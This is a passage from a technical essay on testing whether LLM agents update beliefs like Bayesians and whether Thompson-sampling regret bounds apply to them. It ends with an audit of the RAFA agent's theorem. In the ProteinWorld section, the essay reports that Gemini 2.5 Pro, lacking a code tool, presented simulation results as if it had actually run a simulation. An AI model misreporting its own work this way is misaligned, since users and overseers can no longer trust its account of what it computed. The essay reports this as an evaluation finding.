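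*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) reports similar tests, called "Bayesian wind tunnels", on transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs. In one task, a secret rule pairs each of 20 symbols with a different output symbol, and the network sees the pairs one at a time. After 15 pairs, five outputs remain, so the exact prediction gives each a probability of 1/5. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules, far too many to memorise. For a transformer with 2.7 million parameters, the entropy of the predictions differed from the exact entropy by an average of 0.003 bits. That is very accurate, but the exact answer only requires tracking which outputs have appeared.

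A second task, which requires real updating, uses a hidden Markov model that moves between five hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The sequence begins with a description of the model's probabilities, so the network only has to infer the current state. With 20 observations, the length used in training, the entropy error was 0.000075 bits. It rose to 0.013 bits with 30 observations and 0.029 with 50. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth rise as evidence that the network learned a general procedure, not one tied to the training length. This is plausible, but the error grew almost 400-fold, which matters for theorems about long runs.

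They also report distances between the full distributions. For the hidden Markov task, the average KL divergence is 0.00011 and the average total variation distance is 0.018. Both figures are small, but they can't both be correct for the same predictions, because Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to 0.0074 when the KL divergence is 0.00011.

The exact match also depended on the training set-up. When Agarwal and colleagues compared architectures, they used another transformer of about the same size, and its entropy error on the hidden Markov task was 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the first transformer. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, matched the transformer on the pairing task, but on the hidden Markov task it did no better than a network with no mechanism for handling sequences.

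### When training doesn't find the Bayesian answer

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) makes the hypothesis space harder. Each rule maps the numbers 0 to 15 to one another. Half the time, the rule is a shift, which adds a fixed number and wraps round after 15. Otherwise, it is a randomly chosen one-to-one mapping. The network has to infer which kind of rule it is while predicting the next output.

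Suppose the first two pairs are consistent with adding 3. A random shift produces them with probability 1/16, since only one of the 16 shifts fits. A random one-to-one mapping produces them with probability 1/16 × 1/15. The pairs are therefore 15 times as likely under a shift, and the posterior probability of a shift rises from 1/2 to 15/16. A third pair that fits multiplies the odds by 14 and raises the probability to 210/211.

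The table gives the entropy errors of transformers with 2.8 million parameters. In the three rows with relabelled symbols, arbitrary symbols replaced the numbers. The symbols' meanings changed with every sequence in two of these rows and stayed fixed in the third. In the shift task, when the meanings changed, each sequence began with a key that gave the order of the symbols.

| Rule to tell apart from other one-to-one mappings | Symbols | Entropy error (bits) |
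|---|---|---|
| Shift | Ordinary numbers | 0.12 |
| Shift | Relabelled for every sequence | 1.28 |
| Shift | Relabelled once, then fixed | 0.009 |
| Pairs that swap: if 3 goes to 9, then 9 goes to 3 | Ordinary numbers | 0.011 |
| Pairs that swap | Relabelled for every sequence | 0.009 |
| Multiply by one number and add another (17 numbers) | Ordinary numbers | 1.11 |

When the symbols in the shift task changed with every sequence, the network learned to rule out outputs it had already seen but behaved as if shifts didn't exist. Half of its training rules were shifts, so this wasn't a reasonable inference from a different prior. A network with 316 million parameters did little better, with an error of 1.17 bits. A separate network learned to decode the key with 100% accuracy, but another that had to decode the key and add the shift reached only 18.6%, compared with 6.25% by chance.

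These failures are a reason to be cautious about any argument that derives posterior sampling from the training objective, such as the one for the decision-pretrained transformer. The exact Bayesian answer minimizes the loss in every row of the table, but in some rows training never came close to it. Dalal and colleagues note that they didn't try their most successful training methods on the multiply-and-add rules, so that failure may be avoidable. It is unclear whether large pretrained models share the weakness, but agents built on them often have to handle names and codes that have a meaning only within the current history.

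### General-purpose models with an unknown prior

For a general-purpose model, the tester usually has to guess the prior. Gupta and colleagues asked open-weight models with up to 12 billion parameters about coin flips and read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly. Every model favoured heads before seeing any flips. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt made little difference to models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, especially when the prompt said the coin always landed on one side.

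Showing the model actual coin flips improved its predictions more than telling it the coin's bias. As few as three example flips reduced the error substantially, although even 100 didn't eliminate it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most deviations come from bad priors and that the updates are broadly Bayesian.

Their longest experiment makes this conclusion harder to accept. They showed the models 50 flips from a coin with a 75% chance of heads, then 50 from one with a 25% chance. Ordinary Bayesian updating didn't fit the models' predictions, but a rule that multiplies the old counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip fitted much better. The best-fitting values of γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. Under this rule, the total weight of the evidence approaches 1/(1 − γ) after many flips, so even the model that discounted old flips least used the equivalent of only about 11 flips.

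The next table compares exact Bayesian updating with updating that uses a discount factor of 0.5, which is about the value for Gemma 2 2B. Both start from a uniform prior.

| Results so far | Exact prediction | Prediction with γ = 0.5 | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Two successes | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Two successes, then a failure | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
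| Two successes, a failure, a success | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.05 |

This discounted rule is the halfway predictor from the section on simulated data, and it passes the martingale test at every history. Comparing it with an exact baseline reveals the fault after one result if the prior is known. When the prior is unknown, one result isn't enough, because a correct Bayesian with a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior would also predict 0.75.

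Discounting is sensible when the coin may change, as it did in this experiment, so the fitted values don't show that the models would discount as heavily with a fixed coin. If they did discount that heavily, an agent that sampled from the resulting posteriors would never stop exploring. With evidence equivalent to 11 flips per arm and estimates of 0.6 and 0.4, it would pick the worse arm about 16% of the time, no matter how long it had played.

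*BayesBench* (2026) also uses a coin, with one flip per turn for 100 turns and a uniform prior as the reference. Smaller models often kept their predictions too close to 1/2, while larger ones often moved too close to 0 or 1. Part of this overconfidence may come from the prompt, which asks the model to predict the next flip. The test treats the probability of answering "heads" as the model's estimate of the coin's bias, but a model that correctly estimated a 75% chance of heads and then named the more likely side would answer "heads" nearly every time.

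Dalal and colleagues' tests on general-purpose models show how much a guessed prior can matter. The models saw pairs from rules that swap numbers, and the baseline gave such rules a prior probability of 1/2. But the prompt described the rule only as a one-to-one mapping of the numbers 0 to 15. If all such mappings were equally likely, only about one in ten million would consist entirely of swaps. A model that took the prompt literally would therefore be correct to give swap rules a far lower prior probability than the baseline did.

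GPT-4o's estimate of the probability of a swap rule was off by 0.18 on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.50, and the small purpose-trained network's by 0.004. Dalal and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't like for like, since only the small network had trained on the task. The measurements of the larger models were also cruder. For Claude and Gemini, the researchers estimated each distribution from 20 answers, which would underestimate the entropy of a uniform distribution over ten outputs by about 0.4 bits on average.

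Step-by-step reasoning didn't help on this task. When GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reasoned before answering, they were right 6% to 9% of the time, close to the 6.25% chance rate. GPT-4o was right 21% of the time when it answered immediately. When it reasoned, it used the fact that the mapping was one-to-one but didn't notice the swaps.

### General-purpose models with stated probabilities

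Before comparing a model's numbers with a posterior, Filbry and colleagues checked whether the numbers formed a valid probability distribution at all. They used three kinds of Dutch book, with ten scenarios each. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these answers in separate conversations:

- **An event and its negation:** a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 had a probability of 35%, and no blockade or quarantine had 88%, which adds up to 123%.
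- **Nested events:** Russia controlling at least 70% of Donbas had a probability of 60%, but controlling at least 75% had 80%.
- **Two wordings of one event:** at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan had a probability of 3% in one wording and 10% in another.

As the first section reported, such contradictions were common across separate conversations and much rarer within one. The test counts any contradiction, so answers of 30% and 31% to two wordings of one question fail it. The models answered at a temperature of 0.7, so random variation probably caused some of the failures across conversations. Within a conversation, a model's earlier answer of 35% is still in its context, and it can subtract that from 100% when asked about the opposite outcome. The lower failure rate within a conversation is therefore weak evidence that the model holds a stable belief.

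Filbry and colleagues then tested belief updates in two environments. The first was 20 Questions, in which the agent identifies a hidden animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The model proposes candidate animals and judges how well each one fits all the answers so far. For the baseline, a program asks the model about each animal and question separately and multiplies the resulting probabilities. The comparison tests whether the model's overall judgement agrees with its separate answers, even if those answers are wrong.

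Multiplying is valid only if the answers are independent once the animal is fixed, and this may not hold when the model has little information about the animal. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/2 to a uakari being a monkey and 1/2 to it being a bird. It then gives "has fur" and "has no wings" a probability of 1/2 each, and the program multiplies them to get 1/4. But both are true if the uakari is a monkey, so the coherent answer is 1/2. Some of the measured inconsistency could therefore come from the baseline.

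The second environment, ProteinWorld, has a right answer that doesn't depend on the agent. A program generates eight protein classes, their attributes and six experiments, all with made-up names. The prompt contains the prior, the probability distributions and every result so far, and the agent reports the probability of each class. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute, which follows a normal distribution with a different mean and variance for each class. The test used five such worlds, with each class as the true answer once per world, for 40 runs of six experiments each.

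A smaller example with four classes shows how the calculation works. One measurement of an attribute gave −1.466. For the class Xylocorein, the attribute has mean −0.784 and variance 0.430, so the density at that value is 0.354. For Nebulase, with mean 0.943 and variance 0.808, the density is 0.012. The other two densities are almost zero. All four classes started with equal probability, so the posterior for Xylocorein is 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with reasoning.

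In the full results, none of the five models tested without reasoning updated accurately in either environment. By the end of the runs, they assigned the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points below the active oracle's. With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior in the simple ProteinWorld after any number of experiments, and Gemma 4 31B matched the active oracle. Reasoning also helped all three in 20 Questions, where Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were mostly arithmetic slips or answers cut short by the reasoning length limit.

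In the hard version, the hidden attributes affect one another and each experiment depends on several of them. No formula gives the likelihood, so the program estimates it by Monte Carlo simulation, averaging over many randomly drawn sets of attributes. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to one example with two results.

| Protein class | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
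|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation. It couldn't run one, but it reported results as if it had. When the prompt ruled out simulation, it replaced some uncertain attributes with their averages and gave zero probability to two classes whose combined probability should have been 42%. With a Python tool, it wrote and ran a suitable simulation. Across all runs of the hard version, using code brought both the KL divergence and the gap to the active oracle close to zero.

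The reference calculation may not be exact here. It multiplies the likelihoods of the two results as if they were independent given the class, but both experiments in the example depend on the same two hidden attributes. If those attributes stay fixed during a run, the results aren't independent given the class. Gemini's program allowed for this dependence by multiplying the likelihoods within each simulated set of attributes and then averaging. The two sets of answers differ by at most 1.4 percentage points, so the dependence matters little in this example, but researchers still have to check the reference calculation's assumptions as carefully as the model's answers.

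### From built tasks to working agents

Filbry and colleagues' results seem to reflect a real ability, and they make it hard to claim that language models can't do Bayesian inference in context. It is much less certain how far this ability extends to an agent's ordinary work.

A model may recognise a textbook problem. After a series of coin flips, the exact prediction under a uniform prior is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), a formula that any large collection of text is likely to contain. ProteinWorld's invented names prevent a model from remembering facts about the proteins, but the simple version still requires normal densities and Bayes' rule, and Gemma began its reasoning by writing out the formula. An agent judging whether a software test failed because of a bug or a bad configuration is given no such formula and has to supply its own prior and likelihood. A researcher could make the tasks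 more realistic by hiding the same bandit results in emails or log files, without changing the exact posterior.

The results are also specific to a particular combination of model, prompt, reasoning setting and tools. On the same question, Gemma 4 31B was either off by 32 percentage points or exactly right, depending on whether reasoning was on. Gemini went from 0.847 to 0.266 for one class when it could run code. A developer who turns off reasoning to save money, or removes the code tool for security, would have to repeat the test. The length of the history matters too, because six experiments or ten questions are weak evidence about an agent that works for hundreds of rounds.

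Computing a posterior on request is also different from acting on one without being asked. In ProteinWorld, the prompt asks for the probabilities, and a program then picks the experiment expected to be most informative given those probabilities. The model never has to decide that it needs a posterior, and nobody asks it to sample from one. In a separate test on 20 Questions, three reasoning models chose the questions themselves and identified the animal about as often as BED-LLM, a system that does most of the probability calculations outside the model. This suggests they chose sensible questions, but the prompt told them to compare the expected information from each question, so this test didn't measure unprompted behaviour either.

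The bandit allows a more direct check. In the running example, a researcher could ask the agent for the probability that A is better in one set of calls, and tell it to earn as much reward as possible in another. An exact posterior sampler would state 5/7 in the first set and pick A 5/7 of the time in the second. If the agent states 5/7 but always picks A, it can do the calculation but doesn't sample from the result. If it states 0.9 and picks A 90% of the time, the sampling may be fine, and the researcher should look for the error in the prior or the updates.

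## How do test results decide whether a regret bound applies?

Suppose an agent reports a 5/7 chance that arm A is the better arm but pulls A every time. It isn't a posterior sampler, so Russo and Van Roy's regret bound doesn't cover it. Its regret could still be low, because the bound limits regret only for agents that meet its conditions.

### What a failure or a pass establishes

The matching identity has to hold at every history, so one clear failure refutes it. The regret bound is then no longer guaranteed, but the agent's regret can still be low or high. The Bayes-optimal policy violates the identity and still does well, while the greedy agent in the bandit with one known arm has three times the regret that the bound allows.

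*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) points out that every algorithm has a regret bound based on its own average information ratio and the entropy of the best action. A researcher could therefore measure the ratio for an agent that doesn't match posterior sampling, using simulated environments with an exact posterior, although the same simulations would also let them measure the agent's regret directly.

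Some failures are also due to chance. If a researcher checks a perfect posterior sampler at 20 histories, with a 5% false alarm rate at each, there is a 64% chance that at least one check fails. The significance level therefore has to be adjusted for the number of histories.

A pass supports only the condition tested, at the histories and settings tested. For example, a predictor that always answers 1/2 passes the martingale test but never learns anything. A finite number of calls also can't show that two probabilities are exactly equal, so a pass can at most put an upper limit on the error. We then need to know how much error the regret bound allows.

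### The coupling argument

Let e be the largest total variation distance, over all histories, between the agent's action probabilities and those of an exact posterior sampler. Suppose both run in the same environment with matched random rewards, so that, for example, the tenth pull of arm A gives the same result in both runs.

1. Both runs start from the same history. As long as their histories agree, we can link their random choices so that the next actions differ with probability at most e. If the sampler picks A with probability 0.714 and the agent with probability 0.715, for instance, one random number between 0 and 1 can decide for both, and they differ only if it falls in the gap.
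2. The probability that the two runs have parted by round t is therefore at most te, and it can't exceed 1.
3. Before they part, they earn the same rewards. Afterwards, the agent can earn at most 1 less than the sampler in each round.

Adding up the rounds gives

extra regret over T rounds ≤ Σₜ min(1, te)

With e = 0.001, the extra regret is at most about 5 over 100 rounds and about 500 over 1,000 rounds. In the two-armed bandit with uniform priors, this raises the 100-round bound from 8.3 to 13.4, which is still below the average loss of 16.7 from choosing arms at random. The 1,000-round bound rises from 26.3 to more than 500, which is more than random choice would lose on average, so it is no longer useful. To keep the extra regret over 1,000 rounds at or below 26.3, e would have to be about 0.00005 or smaller.

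This is a worst case, because step 3 assumes that a single different pull ruins the rest of the run. In a two-armed bandit, a different pull usually just adds a data point. If an agent samples correctly but accidentally pulls the wrong arm once in a thousand rounds, those accidents directly add at most about 1 to its regret over 1,000 rounds.

Measuring such a small error also takes many draws. Estimating a frequency of 5/7 with a standard error of 0.001 takes (5/7 × 2/7)/0.001², or about 204,000 draws, for a single history. After 100 pulls, a two-armed bandit has 176,851 possible combinations of successes and failures, even if we ignore their order. If the agent answers without reasoning, we can read its action probabilities directly instead of drawing repeatedly, but the number of histories is still large.

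*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of step 2 that uses the average error over the histories that one of the two agents produces, so the error doesn't have to be small at every history. A researcher can therefore generate histories with an exact posterior sampler, query the LLM agent at a random sample of them, and add up the average error from each round.

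### Why the errors don't simply add up

The information-theoretic proof limits each round's regret by the information that the agent gains in that round. At the agent's current history, a posterior sampler's expected regret depends on what the sampler would learn from its own action. An agent that takes a different action may never get that information, which leaves its uncertainty unchanged. The proof therefore doesn't show that an agent within e of posterior sampling loses at most e more per round, which would add only 1 over 1,000 rounds if e is 0.001.

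An agent can closely match a posterior sampler's action probabilities and still have much higher regret. Suppose that, with probability 0.999, one of a million ordinary arms always pays 1, the others pay nothing, and a special arm, X, pays a small amount that identifies the winning arm. With probability 0.001, no ordinary arm pays anything and X always pays 1. A posterior sampler tries X about once in a thousand rounds, and after the first try it knows the best arm. A second agent copies the sampler, except that it never tries X unless X has already been tried. Its action probabilities are within about 0.001 of the sampler's at every history, but it almost never finds the winning arm. Over 1,000 rounds, its regret is about 368 higher than the sampler's.

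This is close to the worst case the coupling argument allows. The exact upper bound on the probability that the coupled runs have diverged by round t is 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ, and using it instead of te lowers the upper bound on extra regret from 500 to 368.

The proof in Xiuyuan Lu and Benjamin Van Roy's *Ensemble Sampling* (2017) contained a mistake of this kind. The paper analysed a substitute for posterior sampling that needs less computation because it keeps a fixed number of models. Each round, the method picks one model at random, takes the action that is best in that model, and updates all the models with the new result plus some random noise. The paper claimed that this method's regret exceeds Thompson sampling's by at most a small constant per round. Qin, Wen and colleagues found in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) that the proof added up the regret of the actions Thompson sampling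 would choose given ensemble sampling's histories, and treated the total as the regret of a real Thompson sampling run. A real run would have produced different histories. According to *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023), Lu and Van Roy confirmed the flaw in an updated manuscript.

### A bound that counts the agent's own information

Qin and colleagues also found a way to repair the argument. Write q(a) for the agent's probability of taking action a and p(a) for the posterior probability that a is best, both given the history. They split the expected regret of a round into two parts, G + D, where

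G = Σₐ √(q(a) × p(a)) × (E[reward of a | h, a is best] − E[reward of a | h])

and D is the remainder, which is zero when q and p are equal. Because q(a) appears inside G, the proof can relate G to the information from the agent's own action. The remainder is limited by the Hellinger distance between q and p:

d_H = √( Σₐ (√q(a) − √p(a))² )

Their Theorem 2 holds for any algorithm in bandits with Gaussian priors and rewards, where the average reward of each action is a linear function of some unknown numbers. The same steps work for a K-armed bandit with rewards between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1/2 from every reward, which doesn't change regret, gives

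Bayesian regret ≤ √(K × H(A*) × T / 2) + Σₜ E[d_H in round t]

The average is over histories that the agent itself produces. If there are two arms and the total variation distance is at most 0.001, the Hellinger distance is at most 0.032.

| Rounds | Bound for an exact sampler | With error 0.001, by coupling | With error 0.001, by Hellinger distance | Coin-tosser's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
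| 100 | 8.3 | 13.4 | 11.5 | 16.7 |
| 1,000 | 26.3 | 527 | 58 | 167 |

This doesn't contradict the million-arm example, because K is so large there that the square-root term alone exceeds the number of rounds.

Histories where the data have nearly ruled out an arm deserve the most attention, because a small error there adds far more to the bound than an equally small error where the choice is still uncertain. If the correct probability of picking an arm is 5/7, an error of 0.001 gives a Hellinger distance of only 0.0011. If the correct probability is 0, the same error gives a distance of 0.032.

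It also gives a more realistic target for the number of calls. With n calls at a history with two arms, sampling noise alone makes a perfect sampler appear about 1/(2√n) away from the posterior. This distance is 0.05 for 100 calls and 0.01 for 2,500 calls, which correspond to 50 and 10 units of regret over 1,000 rounds if the researcher uses the raw estimates.

The theorem applies to every agent, but its bound is very loose for agents far from posterior sampling. For the greedy agent with one known arm, the Hellinger distance is 0.67 in every round, so the bound for 1,000 rounds is nearly 700, while the agent's actual regret is 80.

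### Ensembles and a second route to a guarantee

For ensemble sampling with M models, Qin and colleagues prove an added term of

η × T × √(K × ln(6TM) / M)

where η depends on the size of the rewards. With two actions, 30 models and 1,000 rounds, the square root is 0.90, so the bound allows a large loss in every round. Yet they note that ensembles of up to 30 models do well in many practical problems. To get the same growth rate as Thompson sampling, the theorem needs a number of models proportional to T, which, as *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* observes, "largely defeats the purpose of ensemble sampling".

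Later proofs needed far fewer models. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) proves regret of order d^(3/2) × √T with an ensemble of order d × log T models, where d is the number of unknown quantities. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (2026) gives a bound of order d√(T log K), up to logarithmic factors, for K actions per round. Its proof requires the sampled model to be optimistic about the best available reward often enough, but doesn't require the ensemble to match the posterior. So a small ensemble can fail the frequency test and lose Russo and Van Roy's guarantee while another regret bound still applies.

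An LLM agent that keeps notes can resemble an ensemble. Suppose it writes down three guesses about arm B at the start, each a fair draw from the posterior, and follows one at random each round. In the bandit with one known arm, there is a 22% chance that all three guesses rate B below A. If they do, the agent never tries B, so it never collects the data that would correct its guesses. The proofs in the previous paragraph don't cover this agent because they assume each model in the ensemble receives random noise in a specific way.

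### When the posterior is only approximate

In an ensemble, the agent's action frequencies get closer to the posterior as the number of models grows. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, study an error that stays small but never disappears. They measure it with the α-divergence, a family of distances that includes the KL divergence in both directions, and find that the agent's regret can grow in proportion to T however small the allowed error is. How this happens depends on the direction of the divergence.

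If the data have ruled out arm B but the agent still picks it 5% of the time, the KL divergence with the posterior as the true distribution is only −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. A limit on this divergence therefore allows the agent to waste 5% of its pulls forever. Phan and colleagues prove that, with two arms, a limit on the α-divergence allows this kind of persistent waste for every α above 0, as long as the prior gives each arm some chance of being the better one.

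In the opposite direction, the same fault has an infinite divergence, because the agent takes an action that the posterior gives zero probability. But the divergence in this direction can stay small even if the agent never tries an action that might be the best one. The greedy agent in the bandit with one known arm always picks A, which has a 60% chance of being better, so the divergence is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. It stays there because pulling A reveals nothing about B. If A gave a reward 90% of the time instead, the divergence would be only 0.105, and the agent would still never try B. Phan and colleagues' theorem for this case covers every α below 1 and requires a prior under which arm 2's average reward is independent of the difference between the arms. The simplest example is a prior under which arm 2's average reward is known. The theorem shows that a bad approximation of this kind exists,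 not that every approximation with the same error behaves this way.

A simulation illustrated how a posterior that is too wide or too narrow can increase regret. It used two arms with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and a prior that favoured the worse arm. One agent sampled from a posterior 4.5 times too wide, and another from a posterior 0.3 times the correct width. Over 100 rounds and 1,000 repetitions, both had more regret than exact Thompson sampling. The first explored too much, while the second mostly kept to the worse arm.

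Random exploration partly remedies neglect. If the agent occasionally picks an arm uniformly at random, with a probability that falls towards zero slowly enough for the total number of these pulls to grow without limit, its regret grows more slowly than T. This holds for α ≤ 0, even if the error is large, under certain conditions on the prior and the rewards, which are met by cases such as independent Gaussian priors with Gaussian rewards. The random pulls make the posterior concentrate on the best arm, and the limit on the divergence then makes the agent's choices concentrate on it too. This can be slow. When the posterior gives the wrong arm a probability of one in a million, an agent with a divergence of 0.5 can still pick it about 5% of the time. The theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't restore the √T bound.

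*Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) addresses the same problem for linear bandits and also notes that bounding one α-divergence is not enough. A test of an agent therefore needs to check for both faults, because a single small KL divergence between the agent's choices and the posterior leaves one of them undetected.

### When the prior is wrong

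An agent can also sample faithfully from the wrong posterior because it started with the wrong prior. Simchowitz and colleagues limit the cost of this mistake. Let ε be the total variation distance between the agent's prior and the true one, and let B be the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst arms. Then

loss from the wrong prior over T rounds ≤ 2 × T² × ε × B

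The proof first shows that the average distance between the two posteriors never exceeds 2ε. An unusual history can move them much further apart, but such histories are rare. A posterior sampler's action depends only on the environment it draws, so its action probabilities under the two posteriors also differ by at most 2ε on average. The coupling argument then gives the result. If an agent draws n environments each round and takes the action with the highest reward in any of them, the bound is n times as large.

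Because of the T² factor, the bound is useful only when the distance is very small. Suppose the agent's prior for one arm is Beta(1.01, 1) instead of the uniform Beta(1, 1). The two priors are almost indistinguishable, with a distance of 0.0037, but the bound on the loss over 100 rounds is already 73. An agent that picks arms by coin toss loses 16.7. For the pessimistic prior Beta(1, 9), the distance is 0.68, and the bound exceeds the total possible reward for any number of rounds.

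No general theorem can give a much smaller bound. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems with far more arms than rounds in which a posterior sampler with the wrong prior loses about half of T²ε. With only two arms, the real loss from a nearly correct prior must be far smaller than the bound, since both arms soon produce enough data to outweigh the prior. Over a very long run, it may be enough for the agent's prior to give the truth a little probability. The bound is most useful for short runs, where the agent has little time to correct its prior. In Simchowitz and colleagues' experiment with six arms and ten rounds per task, learning the prior from earlier tasks worked clearly better than Thompson sampling with a wrong prior.

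Applying this theorem to an LLM is also difficult because the model's predictions can show that ε is at least some value, but not that it is small. A model that gives arm B a 1/10 chance of success on its first pull, where 1/2 is correct, must have a prior at least 0.4 away from the true one. A model that predicts 1/2 could have the right prior, or one that puts all its probability on a success rate of exactly 1/2. Longer sequences of predictions raise the lower limit on ε if the prior is wrong, but no finite number of them gives an upper limit.

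### Good predictions don't guarantee good choices

The KL divergence between a model's predictions and the exact Bayesian ones is much easier to measure than an action frequency, but a small divergence doesn't limit the error in the agent's action probabilities. For example, the greedy agent in the bandit with one known arm has zero predictive KL divergence at every history, yet its action probabilities are off by 0.4.

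The same thing can happen to an agent that does sample but starts with a Beta(1, 9) prior on arm B. In most runs it pulls only arm A, which it predicts perfectly, so its error about B never affects the score.

Small errors on arms that the agent does pull can also have large effects on its choices. If two arms each have 256 results and equal success rates near 1/2, a posterior sampler would pick each arm half the time. In this case, the smaller Qwen2.5 model's excess loss of 0.02 bits corresponds to an error of about eight percentage points in the estimated success rate. If the error raises the estimate for one arm and the agent is as certain as it should be, it will pick that arm about 97% of the time. The regret per round is modest because the two arms are probably close in value, but the agent's choices are far from those of a posterior sampler.

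Phan and colleagues prove that an error in the posterior itself has a bounded effect on the agent's actions. The action probabilities diverge from the correct ones by at most as much as the agent's posterior diverges from the correct posterior, because the action depends only on the sampled environment. Predictions, by contrast, average over the posterior, which hides its uncertainty.

### Four verdicts

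These results suggest a procedure for deciding whether a given theorem covers a given agent:

1. List every condition of the theorem, including those built into the algorithm, such as when the agent draws a new sample. The agent here means the whole system: model, prompt, temperature, reasoning setting, notes and tools.
2. Check the program's code for the conditions it can settle. Test the others, and record an upper confidence limit on each error as well as an estimate.
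3. For each error, look for a theorem that converts it into extra regret.
4. Add the extra regret to the bound, and compare the total with what a trivial agent, such as a coin-tosser, would lose.

Each condition then gets one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | When to give it | Example in a two-armed bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Applies | The condition holds by construction or by proof | A program counts results and draws from the correct Beta posteriors |
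| Applies with an added term | The condition holds up to a measured error, and a theorem converts the error into regret | The agent's average Hellinger distance is at most 0.02, which adds 20 over 1,000 rounds |
| Does not apply | The condition clearly fails, and no useful theorem covers the failure | The agent runs at temperature 0 and always picks the leading arm |
| Untested | Nobody has measured the error, or the test can't detect it | The agent passes the martingale test, but nobody has checked its action frequencies |

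If any one condition doesn't apply, neither does the theorem as a whole. Otherwise, if any condition is untested, the whole theorem is untested, however well the agent does on the other conditions. It makes sense to add up the extra terms only when every condition has passed. If their total exceeds the trivial agent's loss, the theorem is true of the agent but useless.

Tests can hardly show that a regret bound applies unchanged to an LLM that makes the choices itself, because no number of calls can establish that the LLM exactly matches a posterior sampler at every history. The best realistic result is a bound that includes an added term and holds with, say, 95% confidence.

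### An audit of RAFA's Theorem 5.10

Theorem 5.10 bounds the regret of RAFA with posterior sampling. The agent to audit is RAFA as Liu and colleagues ran it in experiments on four tasks: Game of 24, household chores in the text world ALFWorld, block stacking, and noughts and crosses.

The theorem requires drawing an environment from the posterior. In the experiments, an LLM predicts the results of candidate actions, another LLM call scores them, and a search picks the best plan. Liu and colleagues don't describe any step that draws an environment. The LLM's temperature may add some randomness, but nobody compared that randomness with a posterior. Liu and colleagues suggest resampling the memory buffer as a substitute, but this fails when the agent has never tried an action, as shown earlier.

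Another difficulty is that the assumption, as worded, compares the sampled and true environments one state and action at a time, while the proof needs them to match as a whole. Suppose exactly one of two boxes pays, and each is equally likely to be the one. An LLM asked about each box in a separate call could correctly answer "pays" half the time for each. But a quarter of the time, neither box would pay in the sampled environment, which can't happen in the real one. A test of this condition therefore has to check the sampled environment as a whole.

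Assumption 5.5, the regularity condition, limits how quickly observations can become less informative. With the two boxes, opening one gives one bit (ln 2 nats) of information the first time and none after that. The condition would require ln 2 ≤ 4η × 0, which no value of η satisfies.

RAFA's theoretical agent samples a new environment and replans only after the entropy has fallen by more than one bit. If its sampled environment puts the reward in the wrong box, it opens that box and finds nothing. The entropy has then fallen by exactly one bit, so the agent keeps its plan and opens the same empty box forever. Assumption 5.5 excludes this problem, so it isn't a counterexample to the theorem. But household tasks involve many facts that one look can settle, such as whether a mug is in a cupboard, and the assumption appears to fail there too. The linear problems for which Liu and colleagues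 prove the assumption are very different from household tasks.

The planner's value estimates must satisfy the planning equations to within ε at every state and for every action. Value iteration achieves this if it looks far enough ahead, which means 68 steps for rewards up to 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01. In the experiments with tree search, the LLM proposed only one to four candidate actions at each step, so the planner never considered most of the alternatives. Nobody measured ε, but an error of 0.01 would add regret on the order of 100 over 1,000 steps.

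In the experiments, RAFA replanned after an unexpected reward (Game of 24), after 20 failures in a row (ALFWorld) or after a wrong prediction (noughts and crosses). These rules are sensible, but they differ from the theorem's rule, which uses entropy that can't be calculated without the exact posterior. The proof also seems to need new draws at times fixed in advance, which conflicts with the theorem's schedule.

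| Condition | RAFA in the experiments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and values have a finite limit | Tasks with bounded scores | Applies |
| Environments come from the prior behind the posterior | Benchmark tasks with no stated prior | Untested |
| The agent draws a whole environment from the posterior | Prediction and search, with no draw | Does not apply |
| Observations don't suddenly stop being informative | One look can settle a fact | Does not apply |
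| The planner is nearly optimal | A few candidate actions per step, error not measured | Untested |
| The agent redraws on the required schedule | Replans after surprises or repeated failures | Does not apply |

Theorem 5.10 doesn't apply to RAFA as tested, and its bound might be of little use even for an agent that met every condition. The constants in the proof of the related Theorem 5.8, which uses an exploration bonus, give a rough idea of how large the bound is. Suppose rewards go up to 1, the discount factor is 0.9, η is 1, the planner is perfect and the agent has one bit of uncertainty to resolve. The bound then stays above the largest possible regret for almost 2,900 steps, and a Game of 24 run ends long before that.

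RAFA completed 99% of the 134 ALFWorld tasks even though it did not draw from a posterior. Reflexion, an earlier agent that also learns from feedback, completed 93%.

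## If the bound does not apply, what can be changed?

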